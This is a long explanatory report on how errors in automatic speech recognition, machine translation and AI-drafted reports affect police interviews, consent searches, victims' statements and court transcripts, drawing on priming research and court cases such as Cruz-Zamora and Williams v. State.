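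Lawyers who defended the current system told Fraser that judges listen to the recording themselves and remove misleading passages before jurors see the transcript. This safeguard relies on a judge's sense of having heard the words. Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, tested how reliable that sense is.

Fifty students, most of them taking a forensic linguistics course, listened to 15 seconds of the call. They had a transcript of the clear speech on either side of the breathing, but nothing for the breathing itself. They listened three times:

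1. With no suggestion, they said whether they heard words, what the words were, and how confident they were.
2. Half of them read that some people hear "I shot the prick", and the other half that some people hear "I can't breathe". They said whether the caller might have said it, and again rated their confidence.
3. Each group received the other suggestion and answered the same questions.

In the first step, nobody heard "I shot the prick". About a third heard "I can't breathe", and 38% heard no words at all. About half of the group given "I shot the prick" as the first suggestion accepted it, and nearly all who accepted it expressed confidence. Many of them had been confident about a different answer moments earlier. All but one changed their minds again after the next suggestion.

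The other group started with "I can't breathe", and 84% accepted it. About half of this group accepted "I shot the prick" when it came next, with only slightly less confidence than the first group.

Participants were asked only whether someone "might have said" a phrase, and agreeing to that is easier than claiming to have heard it. The study was also small. But the participants had advantages that few judges have. They knew the experiment was about hearing, most had studied some linguistics, and they had first listened without a suggestion. They also knew nothing about the murders, whereas a judge knows the whole case. Fraser and Kinoshita did not test judges, but they see no reason to expect judges to resist priming any better.

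Courts sometimes give jurors two versions of a disputed passage and let them choose. In this experiment, 68% of those who had already seen "I shot the prick" accepted "I can't breathe", compared with 84% of those who saw "I can't breathe" first. The difference is only four people and could be chance, but the larger experiment found a similar effect. Harrington also advises against giving jurors competing versions, because they may favour whichever they see first, which will often be the prosecution's.

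After the first suggestion, the share of people who heard no words fell from 38% to 14%. This matters because Whisper and other systems sometimes invent text during silence. An officer who checks an invented sentence against breathing or background noise may begin to hear it, when the whole line should be deleted.

### Why careful people are affected too

Automation bias makes people skip the check or give it too little weight, while priming by the transcript affects what they hear during the check. More time, a lighter caseload or a stronger sense of responsibility might persuade an officer to play the whole recording, which would catch many errors. But she still could not hear the recording as she would have without the transcript. Even if a computer log proved that she had listened to every minute, she could have misheard what was said.

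Priming does not depend on trust in computers either. In Fraser's experiments, many listeners heard phrases that police officers had misheard or that Fraser had made up. An officer who dislikes AI can likewise hear words that software printed. The two effects can also add up, since an officer who trusts the software may play only a few doubtful lines and then mishear those.

The obvious solution is to hide the transcript from the checker, but Fraser points out that without any help, a listener may be unable to understand an indistinct recording at all. A later section describes procedures that try to keep the help and limit the harm.

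### Correcting a transcript that software produced

Fraser's experiments did not use ASR transcripts. Harrington's group at York tested the situation police forces now face by giving people an ASR transcript and asking them to find and correct the errors. Participants left many uncorrected, including some that changed the meaning. When the speaker said "But yeah, no" and the software printed "Yeah I know", only 40% of participants corrected it.

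Harrington treats the original as a denial and the transcript as an acknowledgement. If a detective had just accused a suspect, that difference could decide how a jury understood the answer. People understandably missed it, because "no" and "know" sound identical and the only audible differences were the "But" at the start and the short "I" in the middle.

The 40% figure describes one error, which Harrington chose as an illustration, so it does not mean that people generally miss 60% of errors. Harrington's evidence to the House of Lords does not include the number of participants or any result for people who listened without a transcript, and the York group does not appear to have published the experiment in full. Some participants may have missed the error because of priming, and others because the two phrases sound alike.

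A German study gives fuller figures, though for a different task. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) studied live captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*. Sixty volunteers, mostly computer science students, worked in groups of three to correct an automatic transcript while a ten-minute science video played. The speaker was a professional with clear pronunciation, and all the volunteers were native German speakers.

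The automatic transcript had a word error rate of 9.3%. After 20 groups corrected it, the average rate was 6.2%, with a range of 5.2% to 7.4%. In a text of 1,381 words, the groups reduced about 128 errors to about 86 on average. The researchers tried four ways of dividing the work, including giving some editors the sound 10 or 20 seconds late, but none was significantly better than the others.

These volunteers could not pause or rewind, and they had to type fast enough to keep up with the speaker. An officer who checks an interview can replay a line many times, so she should catch more errors. But she usually works alone, with a less clear recording of several speakers. The study did not measure how many errors remained because of priming and how many because the editors ran out of time.

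The two tasks also need different levels of accuracy. Deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers rated captions with 2–5% of words wrong as significantly easier to understand than captions with 10–15% wrong. An error rate of 5% may be good enough for following a science video, but in a suspect interview it would leave 50 errors in every 1,000 words. Kuhn and colleagues think that people tend to correct the errors that affect meaning most, which would make the remaining errors less serious. Their main evidence is that the editors also corrected some punctuation and capital letters despite instructions to ignore both, but this doesn't show that they would notice a missing "not".

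Concentrating on individual words also made the video harder to follow. In a quiz about it, editors answered an average of 4 questions correctly, compared with 5.5 for people who had only watched it. Thirty-three of the editors said they could not follow the content at all. An officer busy correcting words may similarly fail to notice that an answer no longer fits the question.

Police forces still have a good reason to start with an automatic draft. Earlier research that Kuhn and colleagues cite found that correcting a draft is faster than typing a transcript from scratch if fewer than 30% of the words are wrong. It saves time because the checker has words to read before she listens, but those words may also prime what she hears.

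### Whether clear audio solves the problem

Fraser deliberately uses very poor recordings, and most police interviews are much clearer. A reasonable objection is that priming hardly matters when anyone can hear the words.

The objection is partly right, because clear sound leaves less for expectation to fill in. Fraser accepts that listeners can be highly discerning in some conditions. The detective's phrase persuaded fewer people than the invented one because it matched the sound less closely. If a suspect says "I did not do it" slowly into a good microphone, an officer who plays the line will probably notice that the "not" is missing from the transcript.

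Even in a clear recording, some words sound the same, such as "no" and "know", or "forced transfers" and "force transfers" in the speech about the Geneva Convention. The checker has to choose between them using context, which includes the transcript. Kuhn and colleagues' volunteers also did not correct about two thirds of the errors in the transcript of a studio recording, though they had little time.

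Many police recordings are clearer than covert recordings but less clear than studio ones. In *Transcription in noise*, Harrington (2026) tested how well ordinary people transcribe such speech without a draft. The study used 24 short clips from mock police interviews, each with one man speaking standard southern English. In the easiest condition, where the noise was mild enough for "fair" intelligibility, the 135 participants got 84.4% of the words right. This fell to 69.2% with moderate noise and 49.4% with heavy noise.

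Missing words made up 57% of the human transcribers' errors in the mildest noise and 73% in the heaviest. People who couldn't hear a word mostly left it out, whereas systems such as Qwen3-ASR can fill the gap with plausible words. An officer checking the system's transcript sees a complete sentence where she would have left a gap, and she needs to be confident that it is wrong before she deletes it.

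Cleaning up a recording with software may not help either. The University of Melbourne's *Forensic audio in context* discusses another of Fraser's experiments, on a true crime documentary whose makers said that "enhancing" an unintelligible recording had revealed four incriminating phrases. Listeners heard nothing like those phrases in the original or the enhanced version until someone suggested them. The enhanced version sounded less harsh but was no more intelligible. However, it made people more willing to accept the suggested phrases, perhaps because a cleaner-sounding recording seems more trustworthy.

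Even a clear recording can be hard to make out when it is played in court. Rhodes has seen courts play recordings through loudspeakers in rooms with so much echo that any speech was extremely difficult to make out. Harrington warns that jurors who struggle to hear a recording may rely more on the transcript. She recommends good headphones, a quiet room and the chance to listen more than once.

Transcription errors can do harm even when the audience can hear the speaker. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 Americans videos of talks by speakers with various accents, with either accurate or faulty subtitles. Viewers rated both the speaker and the talk lower when the subtitles contained errors. The penalty was similar for all the accents, but ASR makes more errors with some accents, so speakers with those accents would be marked down more often. The study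 measured opinions of talks, not judgments of honesty or guilt. Still, a juror who follows a faulty transcript while watching an interview might blame the suspect for confusion caused by the transcript.

### When the check relies on memory

Police officers also use AI to draft incident reports, and the person checking a draft may have only her memory of the incident to check it against. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested whether a false report can change that kind of memory. The 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false information, then took memory tests and gave their views of the incident.

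The false information significantly impaired their memory and changed how they saw the incident. The effect was stronger in people who identified strongly with the police. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect, in which later information alters what people remember about an earlier event. It differs from the priming described above because nobody was trying to make out words in a recording. The result for a police force is similar, though, since an officer could read a false detail, come to remember it and then sincerely confirm that the report is correct.

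The researchers also had some participants actively look for errors in the report and some watch body-worn camera footage of the incident. Both safeguards largely reduced the harm, although Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) more cautiously describe the protection as "partial" in a conference abstract about the research. The participants had also only read about the incident. An officer who was there might remember it better, but she might also have to check the report after a much longer delay or after several similar incidents.

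Watching footage does not always correct the effect of a false report. *In the misinformation age, remember that your memories might be fake news*, from the British security research centre CREST, describes an experiment in which people watched footage of an officer hitting an unarmed civilian with a baton. They also read the officer's report, which contained many factual errors. Their answers about the incident often matched the report, even though they had seen the footage.

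## Police interviews, searches and reports

In June 2026 a federal judge in Michigan played the recording of a police interview and found that an AI transcript had turned a suspect's question into a demand for a lawyer. Detectives in the city of Taylor had interviewed the suspect, Smith, the day after his arrest, in a case that led to charges of sexually exploiting children. According to the ruling, quoted by the electronic evidence website eDiscovery Today, the transcript reads "But I need to have an attorney here," while on the recording Smith asks, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

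American police must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer, but they can continue if he only mentions one. Smith wanted the court to exclude his statements, and the transcript's wording would have given him a strong argument. Judge Terrence Berg relied on the recording instead, ruled that Smith had never clearly asked for a lawyer, and refused to exclude the interview.

The government had given the transcript to the defence and the court as a convenience, and no court reporter had checked it. Berg caught the error because the recording was clear and the ruling depended on a short passage that was worth playing. The transcript is unlikely to have primed him to hear what he did, since he heard something different from the words on the page. If the software had made the opposite mistake and turned a demand for a lawyer into a question, a defence lawyer who read only the transcript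 might never have raised the point, and the judge would have had less reason to listen to the recording.

Patrice (2026) argues in *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* that the bigger problem is the legal test, which ordinary people often fail when they try to ask for a lawyer. As long as courts keep that test, one misheard word out of eight can determine whether a suspect's statements are admissible.

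### "Can I search the car?"

In September 2017, Kansas trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora for driving with a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. Wolting then typed a request to search the car. He took the reply, "yeah, yeah go", as permission, and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

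Because there was no warrant, the prosecution had to prove that Cruz-Zamora had given specific and unequivocal consent. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas decided that the prosecution had not proved this and excluded the drugs as evidence.

English uses the verb "search" both for searching a car and for searching for one, but Spanish normally uses different verbs. "Buscar" means to look for something, while "registrar" and "revisar" can mean to search or examine a place. Google Translate's "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" therefore seemed to ask whether Wolting could look for a car parked in front of them. When the Spanish was put back into Google Translate, it came out as "Can I find the car." This check, called back-translation, takes seconds and requires no Spanish, so Wolting could have tried it at the roadside.

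The officer relied instead on whether Cruz-Zamora's answers seemed appropriate. He noticed some confusion and rephrased a few questions, but an interpreter who reviewed the video counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. At one point Cruz-Zamora seemed to read a question back as "Do you have a driver for the license?" A person can guess what such a question means and answer sensibly, and an officer may take that as proof that the translation was good.

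The court could not establish which question Cruz-Zamora had said yes to. The camera in the police car recorded his spoken answers, but there was no record of what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen, and Wolting was not sure whether he had typed "the car" or "your car". Just before the apparent consent, Wolting had asked whether Cruz-Zamora understood, and one interpreter translated the answer as "No, how?" Another interpreter pointed out that "¿Cómo?", translated here as "how?", could also mean "What do you mean?", so even the human translation may have made Cruz-Zamora sound less confused than he was.

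The prosecution also argued that the mistake was Google's. American courts sometimes admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officer reasonably relied on someone else's mistake. Prosecutors added that an officer who spoke no Spanish could not check a human interpreter's work either. That is true, but an interpreter can ask the officer what he means, notice that the driver is confused and testify later about what each of them said. The court accepted that an officer might reasonably use the app to ask for a name or destination, but not that he could rely on it for consent to a search, especially when he had better options.

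### An unclear word in English

A Pennsylvania trooper, Jeremy Hoy, used the same app on his phone during a traffic stop in December 2018. He and the driver, Vismani Carmenates, passed the phone back and forth. If either man paused, the app stopped recording and began to translate. It left many of Carmenates' longer answers untranslated and turned another into a jumble ending with "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat".

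Hoy then used the app to ask whether he could "see" the luggage. Carmenates said yes, walked to his car and took out a suitcase. Hoy pointed to a different bag, and Carmenates took that out. When Hoy gestured to him to open it, he did, and there was marijuana inside.

The app may have translated "see" correctly. Carmenates testified that he thought Hoy only wanted to see the luggage, which is what Hoy had asked. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania, in *Com. v. Carmenates* (2021), agreed with the trial judge that this was not valid consent and that the drugs were inadmissible. It criticised Hoy for choosing "see" when "search" or "look inside" would have been clearer. The court also considered it critical that Hoy had a Spanish consent form in his car but used the app despite knowing that it made mistakes. A translator can check the wording of a form once, before any officer uses it, whereas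 each new sentence put through an app carries a new risk of error.

The same court had reached the opposite conclusion the year before. In its 2020 opinion in *Com. v. Carmenates*, three judges found that the men had understood each other well enough through the app and gestures, and that Carmenates had shown his consent by opening the bag. They also gave weight to Hoy having returned the driver's documents before he asked about the luggage, although their own summary of the testimony puts the request first. The court withdrew that opinion, and nine judges reheard the case. They found that Hoy was still holding the documents when he asked about the luggage, and agreed with the trial judge that the consent was invalid. A driver standing in the cold while a trooper holds his licence may open a bag without understanding that he could refuse.

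### Courts that accepted consent through an app

Other courts have upheld searches that followed a machine-translated request. *Federal Appeals Court Upholds Iphone Translation For Search Consent*, a news report on Pavel Leiva's case, describes a unanimous ruling that the iTranslate app's translation was close enough to the right question. In *United States of America v. Pavel Leiva*, the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of Illinois had called the dispute "a question of linguistic interpretation and context."

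Context also helped the prosecution in *Salas Antuna*, a 2017 Texas case that Grosdidier (2019) discusses in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way*. The officer first asked in English to search the vehicle, and the driver responded by opening the trunk. The officer then used Google Translate to look up "¿Puedo buscar?" and pointed to his eyes and then to the vehicle. The Kansas court thought the driver's opening the trunk was stronger evidence of understanding than anything Cruz-Zamora had done.

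The most recent of these appeals is *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (2025), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit. A Kentucky trooper typed simple questions into Google Translate and showed the Spanish to the driver, Ceja-Torres, who answered in English and nodded when the trooper asked to search the car. Ceja-Torres later argued that the app could have mistranslated the request, and submitted screenshots in which it translated "search" as the Spanish word for "register". The judges called this speculation. They found no evidence of a mistranslation in the actual conversation, and said a question about registering his vehicle would have visibly confused him.

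The word in those screenshots may not have been a mistake. "Registrar" can mean both "register" and "search", and the US Drug Enforcement Administration's Spanish consent form uses it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, in *United States of America v. Enrique Miranda Martinez* (2024), considered an Alabama stop in which officers used Google Translate for questions about travel. To ask for consent to a search, one officer switched to a phrase from his police training, "¿Me permite registrar vehiculo?" Google Translate turns this into "allow vehicle registration?", but a Spanish-speaking customs officer testified to having made over a thousand consent requests without anyone misunderstanding "registrar". The defence's interpreter preferred "revisar" and reported a colleague's view that nobody in Cuba, where Martinez came from, would understand "registrar" to mean "search",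 but agreed that the officer's meaning was clear in context. The court upheld the conviction. Back-translation, which exposed a real problem in Kansas, would here have flagged a phrase that many Spanish speakers understand.

In 2021 a federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled the opposite way on the same word, "registrar". *Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent* reproduces much of the ruling, *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza*. Prosecutors had offered no evidence that "registrar" means "to search", and the judge would not assume that the app had translated it correctly just because it generally worked well. The app also seemed to have changed the officer's question into a statement that he would like to search, which puts more pressure on a driver. The judge rejected the consent but upheld the search under the rule that police with probable cause can search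 a car without a warrant.

| Case | How the officer asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Leiva* | Through iTranslate, with "buscar" | Consent accepted |
| *Salas Antuna* (2017) | In English, then "¿Puedo buscar?" with gestures | Search upheld because the officer reasonably relied on the app |
| *Cruz-Zamora* (2018) | On a screen, probably "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" | Consent rejected, drugs excluded |
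| *Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021) | Through Google Translate, with "registrar" | Consent rejected, search upheld on another ground |
| *Carmenates* (2021) | Through Google Translate, asking to "see" the luggage | Consent rejected, drugs excluded |
| *Martinez* (2024) | In the officer's own Spanish, with "registrar" | Consent accepted |
| *Ceja-Torres* (2025) | On a screen, through Google Translate | Consent accepted |

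These rulings are weaker evidence of the apps' accuracy than they might seem. Appeal judges largely accept the trial judge's view of the facts, and the Sixth Circuit viewed the evidence in the light most favourable to the government because the trial judge had already ruled for it. The court's reasoning about confusion is also weaker for some errors than for others. A driver probably would look puzzled if a trooper asked to register his car. But Carmenates did not look puzzled by "see", and the people who followed misleading translations in the museum experiment were about as confident as everyone else. A calm answer is therefore poor evidence that the question was translated correctly.

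An app can still be better than no translation. In *State v. Arce* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2025), a driver repeatedly held out his phone so that the person on the line could interpret. The officer refused and asked in English, "You're good if we look?" When the driver did not understand, she rephrased the question as a statement, and he shrugged and said "No problem." After finding cocaine, she called a Spanish interpreter to explain his rights. The court excluded the evidence, although one judge called it a close case. A good translation app would probably have helped the driver more than the officer's English did, and a telephone interpreter would have been better still.

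### A greeting that led to an arrest

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his post. Unlike Cruz-Zamora, who could say that he did not understand, the man was not involved when his words were translated. According to *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on an interpreter's blog, he was a construction worker in the West Bank who had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with an Arabic caption that meant roughly "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

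Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the photograph seemed to support the translation. Police arrested the man and questioned him for several hours. According to the blog, which draws on reports from the time, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the caption before the arrest. The police released him once they discovered the mistake, and Facebook apologised.

The consequences were more direct than in the American cases, because the translation was the reason for the arrest. The error was also far easier to catch, since anyone who read Arabic could have corrected it in seconds. If the police had an Arabic speaker available, as seems likely in the West Bank, this is an example of automation bias and not just of over-reliance. No court ruled on the translation, and similar arrests elsewhere could easily go unreported if the police released the person the same day.

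### Translation on the officer's camera

Police are now replacing the phone app with translation built into body-worn cameras. The main supplier is Axon, an American company that dominates the body-camera market. FOX 13's *Pinellas County Sheriff's Office rolls out AI-powered language translation on body-worn cameras* describes a system in Florida that detects and translates 57 languages. A deputy presses a button twice and starts talking. Jail staff and court bailiffs can use it too. Stockton, California, where almost half the population speaks a language other than English at home, has issued the cameras to more than 300 officers, according to CBS News' *Stockton police roll out AI-powered body cameras that translate over 50 languages*. Police in Fairfax County, Virginia, are piloting the cameras, as CBS News reported in *New police body camera tech in Virginia translates 57 languages*.

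The cameras could solve one of the problems in *Cruz-Zamora*. In Calgary, Canada, turning on translation automatically starts a recording, so an interpreter could later compare the officer's question, the machine's version and the reply. Western Standard's *Calgary police launch real-time translation feature to bridge language barriers* also reports that the device's translations cannot be used as evidence unless a qualified human interpreter has reviewed and certified them. The police tell people they are hearing a machine, not a certified interpreter.

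Calgary's rule does more to keep trials fair than to protect people during street searches. If the camera mistranslates a request to search a bag, the officer can open the bag within seconds, and the interpreter may not hear the recording until months later. A court could then exclude what the officer found, but if the bag contained nothing illegal, there would probably never be a hearing at which anyone checked the translation.

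A Pinellas sergeant praised the new system as more fluid and "human-like" than passing a phone around, and said it made people more comfortable. Faster help in an emergency is a benefit, but a smooth voice may also hide errors that were easier to notice in the older, more awkward apps. The sheriff's office adopted the cameras across the agency after a 90-day trial in which participants gave very positive feedback. FOX 13's report gives no error rate for any of the 57 languages, and neither do the reports from Stockton and Calgary.

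### Victims' statements in Hertfordshire

Police in Hertfordshire, north of London, tested software called ADA that turned the audio of video calls between officers and domestic abuse victims into witness statements and other reports. The Open University evaluated the first version. Its researchers planned to interview the people involved, compare the language of reports written by humans and by AI, and measure the effect on officers' workload.

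The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*, by Paul Walley and Helen Glasspoole-Bird, reports that the AI statements were less readable than the average statement by an officer. This is a little surprising, since language models are usually best at writing fluently. Lower readability could make readers more alert, but a victim who has to confirm a statement must be able to follow it. The evaluation also reports on "hallucinations", in which such software produces inaccurate material.

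Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) report in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that the force has since stopped using its AI transcription tool for calls. They do not say why, so it is unclear whether the evaluation was the reason. They also explain why such a tool is hard to check. Crying can make speech recognition less accurate, and the officer will not remember the whole conversation well enough to correct the text. The victim may not realise that the tool makes mistakes, or that someone could later compare her evidence with the transcript. A conversation produces about a page of text per minute, so even a short one creates pressure to summarise it automatically, which adds another step at which the meaning can change.

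In England and Wales, a court can accept a signed witness statement in place of live testimony if the other side does not object. If the witness does testify, the defence can question her about any difference between her evidence and the statement. A detail that AI software invented in the statement could then make a truthful witness look unreliable.

Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to discuss the risks of 13 uses of AI. Five groups rated the transcription and translation of victims' calls, statements and interviews. One considered the risk low, three medium and one unacceptable. Participants were more comfortable with using AI on recordings that would not become evidence than on emergency calls or material for court. They wanted a person to verify the output and victims to be able to stop the process and go back. Most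 groups doubted that AI would save much time, and one asked, "how much time is being saved if everything is being checked over?" The organisers recruited mainly through a network that works on racial bias in policing, so the ratings do not represent the police or the public as a whole.

West Yorkshire Police have chosen to use AI transcription further from the courtroom. Government Transformation's *West Yorkshire deploys AI-powered insights in police control rooms* describes software that transcribes and categorises recorded calls after they end, and is meant to find patterns and connections that operators' brief notes miss. An error can still mislead an investigator, but the original call is available and nobody has to sign the transcript as their own words.

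### Reports drafted from camera audio

American officers can also have software write their incident reports. Axon's Draft One transcribes body-camera audio and drafts a report from it. Axon researchers described a system of this kind in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), when 326 police agencies were piloting it:

1. The officer enters details such as the type of incident and the seriousness of the charge. The software does not use them to write the draft, so that they cannot colour its account.
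2. An ASR system transcribes the audio, and a large language model turns the transcript into a narrative.
3. Where the model needs information that is not in the transcript, it leaves a marked gap. The officer must edit every gap before continuing.
4. The officer signs the edited draft with her full name and submits it.

Axon designed the gaps and the signature to reduce automation bias. The gaps let the officer add what she saw, which a microphone cannot record, and they at least make her open the draft. But nothing prompts the model to leave a gap where the transcript has dropped a "not", because the sentence is still complete. The same is true when words are attributed to the wrong person, a common error with body-camera footage according to Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026).

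In Axon's own evaluation, officers gave the drafts an average rating of 4.46 out of 5 and said the system saved them about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual time. Twenty-four experts also compared 113 pairs of reports without knowing which report in each pair was written with the system. Reports written with it scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). Scores for completeness, neutrality and objectivity were about the same.

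These results suggest that the system saves time without making reports look worse. They do not show whether the reports were accurate, because the published scores do not include a comparison with the recordings. A report can be coherent and use the right terms while naming the wrong speaker. The time saving also depends on how officers check the draft, since replaying a 22-minute recording once would cancel it out.

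An article in Techdirt's *body cameras* series recalls an AI system in Utah that produced a report in which a police officer turned into a frog. An officer would probably notice that error before signing the report, but could easily miss one that attributed a passenger's words to the driver.

### What the signature changes

When an officer signs a report that a machine drafted from a recording, she adopts it as her own account of what she saw and heard. A prosecutor may rely on it to choose a charge, and a judge to approve a warrant. At an American trial, the prosecution usually cannot use the report in place of her testimony, but she may reread it before she gives evidence, perhaps a year after the incident.

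Suppose an officer finds a bag of drugs in a car and the passenger says, "It's mine." Transcription software attributes the words to the driver, and the draft report generated from the transcript says that the driver admitted owning the bag. If the officer signs the report, the prosecutor has a police witness to a confession. Someone who doubts the report might find the same admission in the transcript, but that doesn't confirm it, because the report was based on the transcript. An officer's unaided report can also be wrong, but it is separate from the recording, so a disagreement between the two can reveal a mistake.

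In court, the defence can question the officer but not the software. The experiment by Spearing and colleagues found that a false detail in an AI-written report can change what people remember, so she may sincerely say that she heard the driver admit it. Jorgensen and colleagues' participants wondered whether police forces could hold officers responsible for AI-written reports without losing the time saved. An officer who is answerable for every sentence needs time to check them all. If the first draft no longer exists, she may not be able to show which sentences she wrote, so some of the laws discussed in a later section deal with keeping that draft.

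## The court record, judges' notes and appeals

The person who signs a trial transcript rarely has to answer questions about it, unlike a police officer who signs an AI-drafted report and may have to defend it in the witness box. Appeal judges usually hear no witnesses, so they rely on the transcript to learn what the witnesses, lawyers and trial judge said.

### How speech becomes a record

In many American courts, a stenographer types shorthand on a special keyboard while people speak, and software turns the shorthand into text. The stenographer often works with a proofreader to correct the text and certify the final version, according to *Capturing the Record* (2025) by NALA, an association of American paralegals. A transcript is certified when a qualified person formally declares it correct. Other courts make a digital audio recording, which someone transcribes later. Florida's Eighteenth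 Judicial Circuit uses both methods.

Appeal judges do not necessarily receive the whole transcript. In Oregon, the person appealing lists the parts of the trial that the record should include, according to guidance from the state's Judicial Department. The other side can add to the list, and the appeal court can order more.

Errors in a transcript's speaker names can affect an appeal as much as errors in its words. American appeal courts generally refuse to consider a complaint about a trial unless the lawyer objected at the time, so the record has to show who objected and when. Appeal judges may also decide that a trial judge's mistake made no difference because the other evidence was strong. If the transcript changes a witness's "I did not see him" to "I did see him", that evidence will look stronger than it was.

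### Two Indiana appeals

In July 2026 the Indiana Court of Appeals complained about the transcript in *Williams v. State*. 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* reports that a man sold drugs to another man, who died of an overdose. The sentence was 40 years, according to Simple Justice's *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on the ruling.

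Judge Paul Felix listed the problems in a footnote, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript* reproduces. The transcript attributed the State's closing argument and a motion, presumably also the State's, to the trial court. It attributed an objection, presumably by Williams, to the bailiff, who keeps order in the courtroom. Many typos changed the meaning of testimony, questions or objections, and the transcript got the names of some lawyers and witnesses wrong.

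Felix inferred from the types of error that generative AI may have helped to prepare the transcript. Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026), a linguistics blog post, argues that the reporter almost certainly used ordinary speech recognition and failed to correct the draft. The distinction is less clear now that some speech recognition systems contain a large language model. Neither the judge nor the post identified the software, and people can make these mistakes too.

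Software could plausibly have caused the wrong names, though. Diarization software usually only numbers the voices, so someone has to add the names or roles. If the software had grouped the prosecutor's voice with the judge's, a person who changed "Speaker 1" to "The Court" would have attributed the prosecutor's whole closing argument to the judge.

The court said the errors complicated its review of the appeal but "did not substantially impede" it. This is believable for the errors it listed, such as attributing objections to the bailiff and the prosecution's closing argument to the judge, because a reader who knows how trials work can guess who was speaking. But the judges could only assess the errors they noticed, and they would probably have missed the omission of "not" from a witness's answer. In its footnote, the court said there were other errors it did not describe, and it did not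 mention comparing the transcript with a recording.

The trial lawyers might remember what a witness really said, but a different lawyer often handles the appeal. Even a lawyer who was at the trial may not remember one answer from hundreds of pages of testimony.

*Williams* followed an earlier case, *Orr v. State* (March 2026), which Felix cited as having "similar errors". The Indiana Supreme Court's *Indiana Appellate Transfer Action* (2026), a list of its decisions on whether to hear further appeals, shows that Felix also wrote the decision in *Orr* and that the justices unanimously declined to review it in May. Declining review does not mean they approved of the transcript. Because the same judge wrote both decisions, the two cases may reflect how closely Felix reads transcripts more than how common the problem is. Other judges may have worked around similar errors without mentioning them.

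### What a certificate is worth

An Indiana rule, which Felix quoted in the footnote, requires the court reporter to certify that the transcript is correct. The certificate lets the court hold the reporter responsible, but it may not show what the reporter did before signing. A reporter who read the draft without playing any of the recording could sign the same declaration as one who listened to all of it while reading.

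*Can AI Transcription Be Trusted With the Official Court Record?*, by the transcription software vendor VIDIZMO, says that practice varies between courts. Some certifiers listen to the whole recording, while others check only the passages the software has flagged as doubtful. Checking a five-hour hearing in full takes at least five hours. Checking only the flagged passages is faster but misses any error the software did not flag.

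A stenographer's certificate has some value even if the proofreading was poor, because she was in the room and wrote down the words as she heard them. If someone certifies a machine's draft without checking it, the certificate adds no evidence that the words are right. It may also make errors harder to find, since a lawyer who sees it has less reason to ask for the recording.

The duty to certify a transcript is also weak evidence that anyone checked it, since holding pilots accountable did not significantly reduce their errors in the flight simulations. In a footnote in *Williams*, Felix reminded the reporter to proofread but did not mention a penalty.

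Courts could better judge how carefully a transcript was checked if they kept the software's draft. VIDIZMO recommends storing it with the recording, the certified version and a log of the reviewer's changes. If the draft and certified version of a 300-page transcript were identical, the reporter probably did not check it properly. Many corrections would be more reassuring, but they would not show how many errors the reporter missed.

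### A transcript the court would not release

The Circuit Court in Fairfax County, Virginia, has recently begun to offer parties uncertified machine transcripts, which nobody checks or corrects. They are for information only, and nobody may rely on one unless all the parties agree and the court gives permission.

In April 2026, Lauren Burke, a writer who was neither a party nor a witness, requested the machine transcript of a child custody trial involving Justin Fairfax, a former lieutenant governor of Virginia. Judge Timothy McEvoy refused in May, in an order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial*. The court had reviewed the transcript and found it "replete with errors, omissions, and other inaccuracies". McEvoy also considered the children's interests and the risk that readers would misunderstand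 what happened at the trial.

This check revealed that the transcript was unreliable without anyone having to rely on a certificate. A court reporter had also attended the trial and could produce a certified version. But the order does not count the errors or give examples, so it does not show whether this transcript was unusually bad or typical of those the court gives to parties.

McEvoy thought people who were not parties to a case were particularly likely to misunderstand such a transcript. This makes sense, because a mother who was at the hearing might notice that the transcript has changed her answer, while a journalist who was not there would have little reason to doubt it. But the mother's memory of the hearing will fade, and some of the legal terms may have been new to her.

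The Volokh Conspiracy estimates that a certified transcript would cost at least hundreds of dollars. A parent who cannot afford one might use the free or cheaper machine transcript to decide whether to appeal, even though the court has told her not to rely on it. If the software left out the judge's worst mistake, she might decide that she has no case.

Ireland's Courts Service plans to use machine transcripts mainly to search recordings. TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) reports that the service tested a tool called the DAR AI Assistant on recordings from courthouses around the country. The tool will help judges and staff find a particular exchange in a five-hour hearing, for example, without listening to all of it. The service will train users to check transcripts against the original audio before relying on them.

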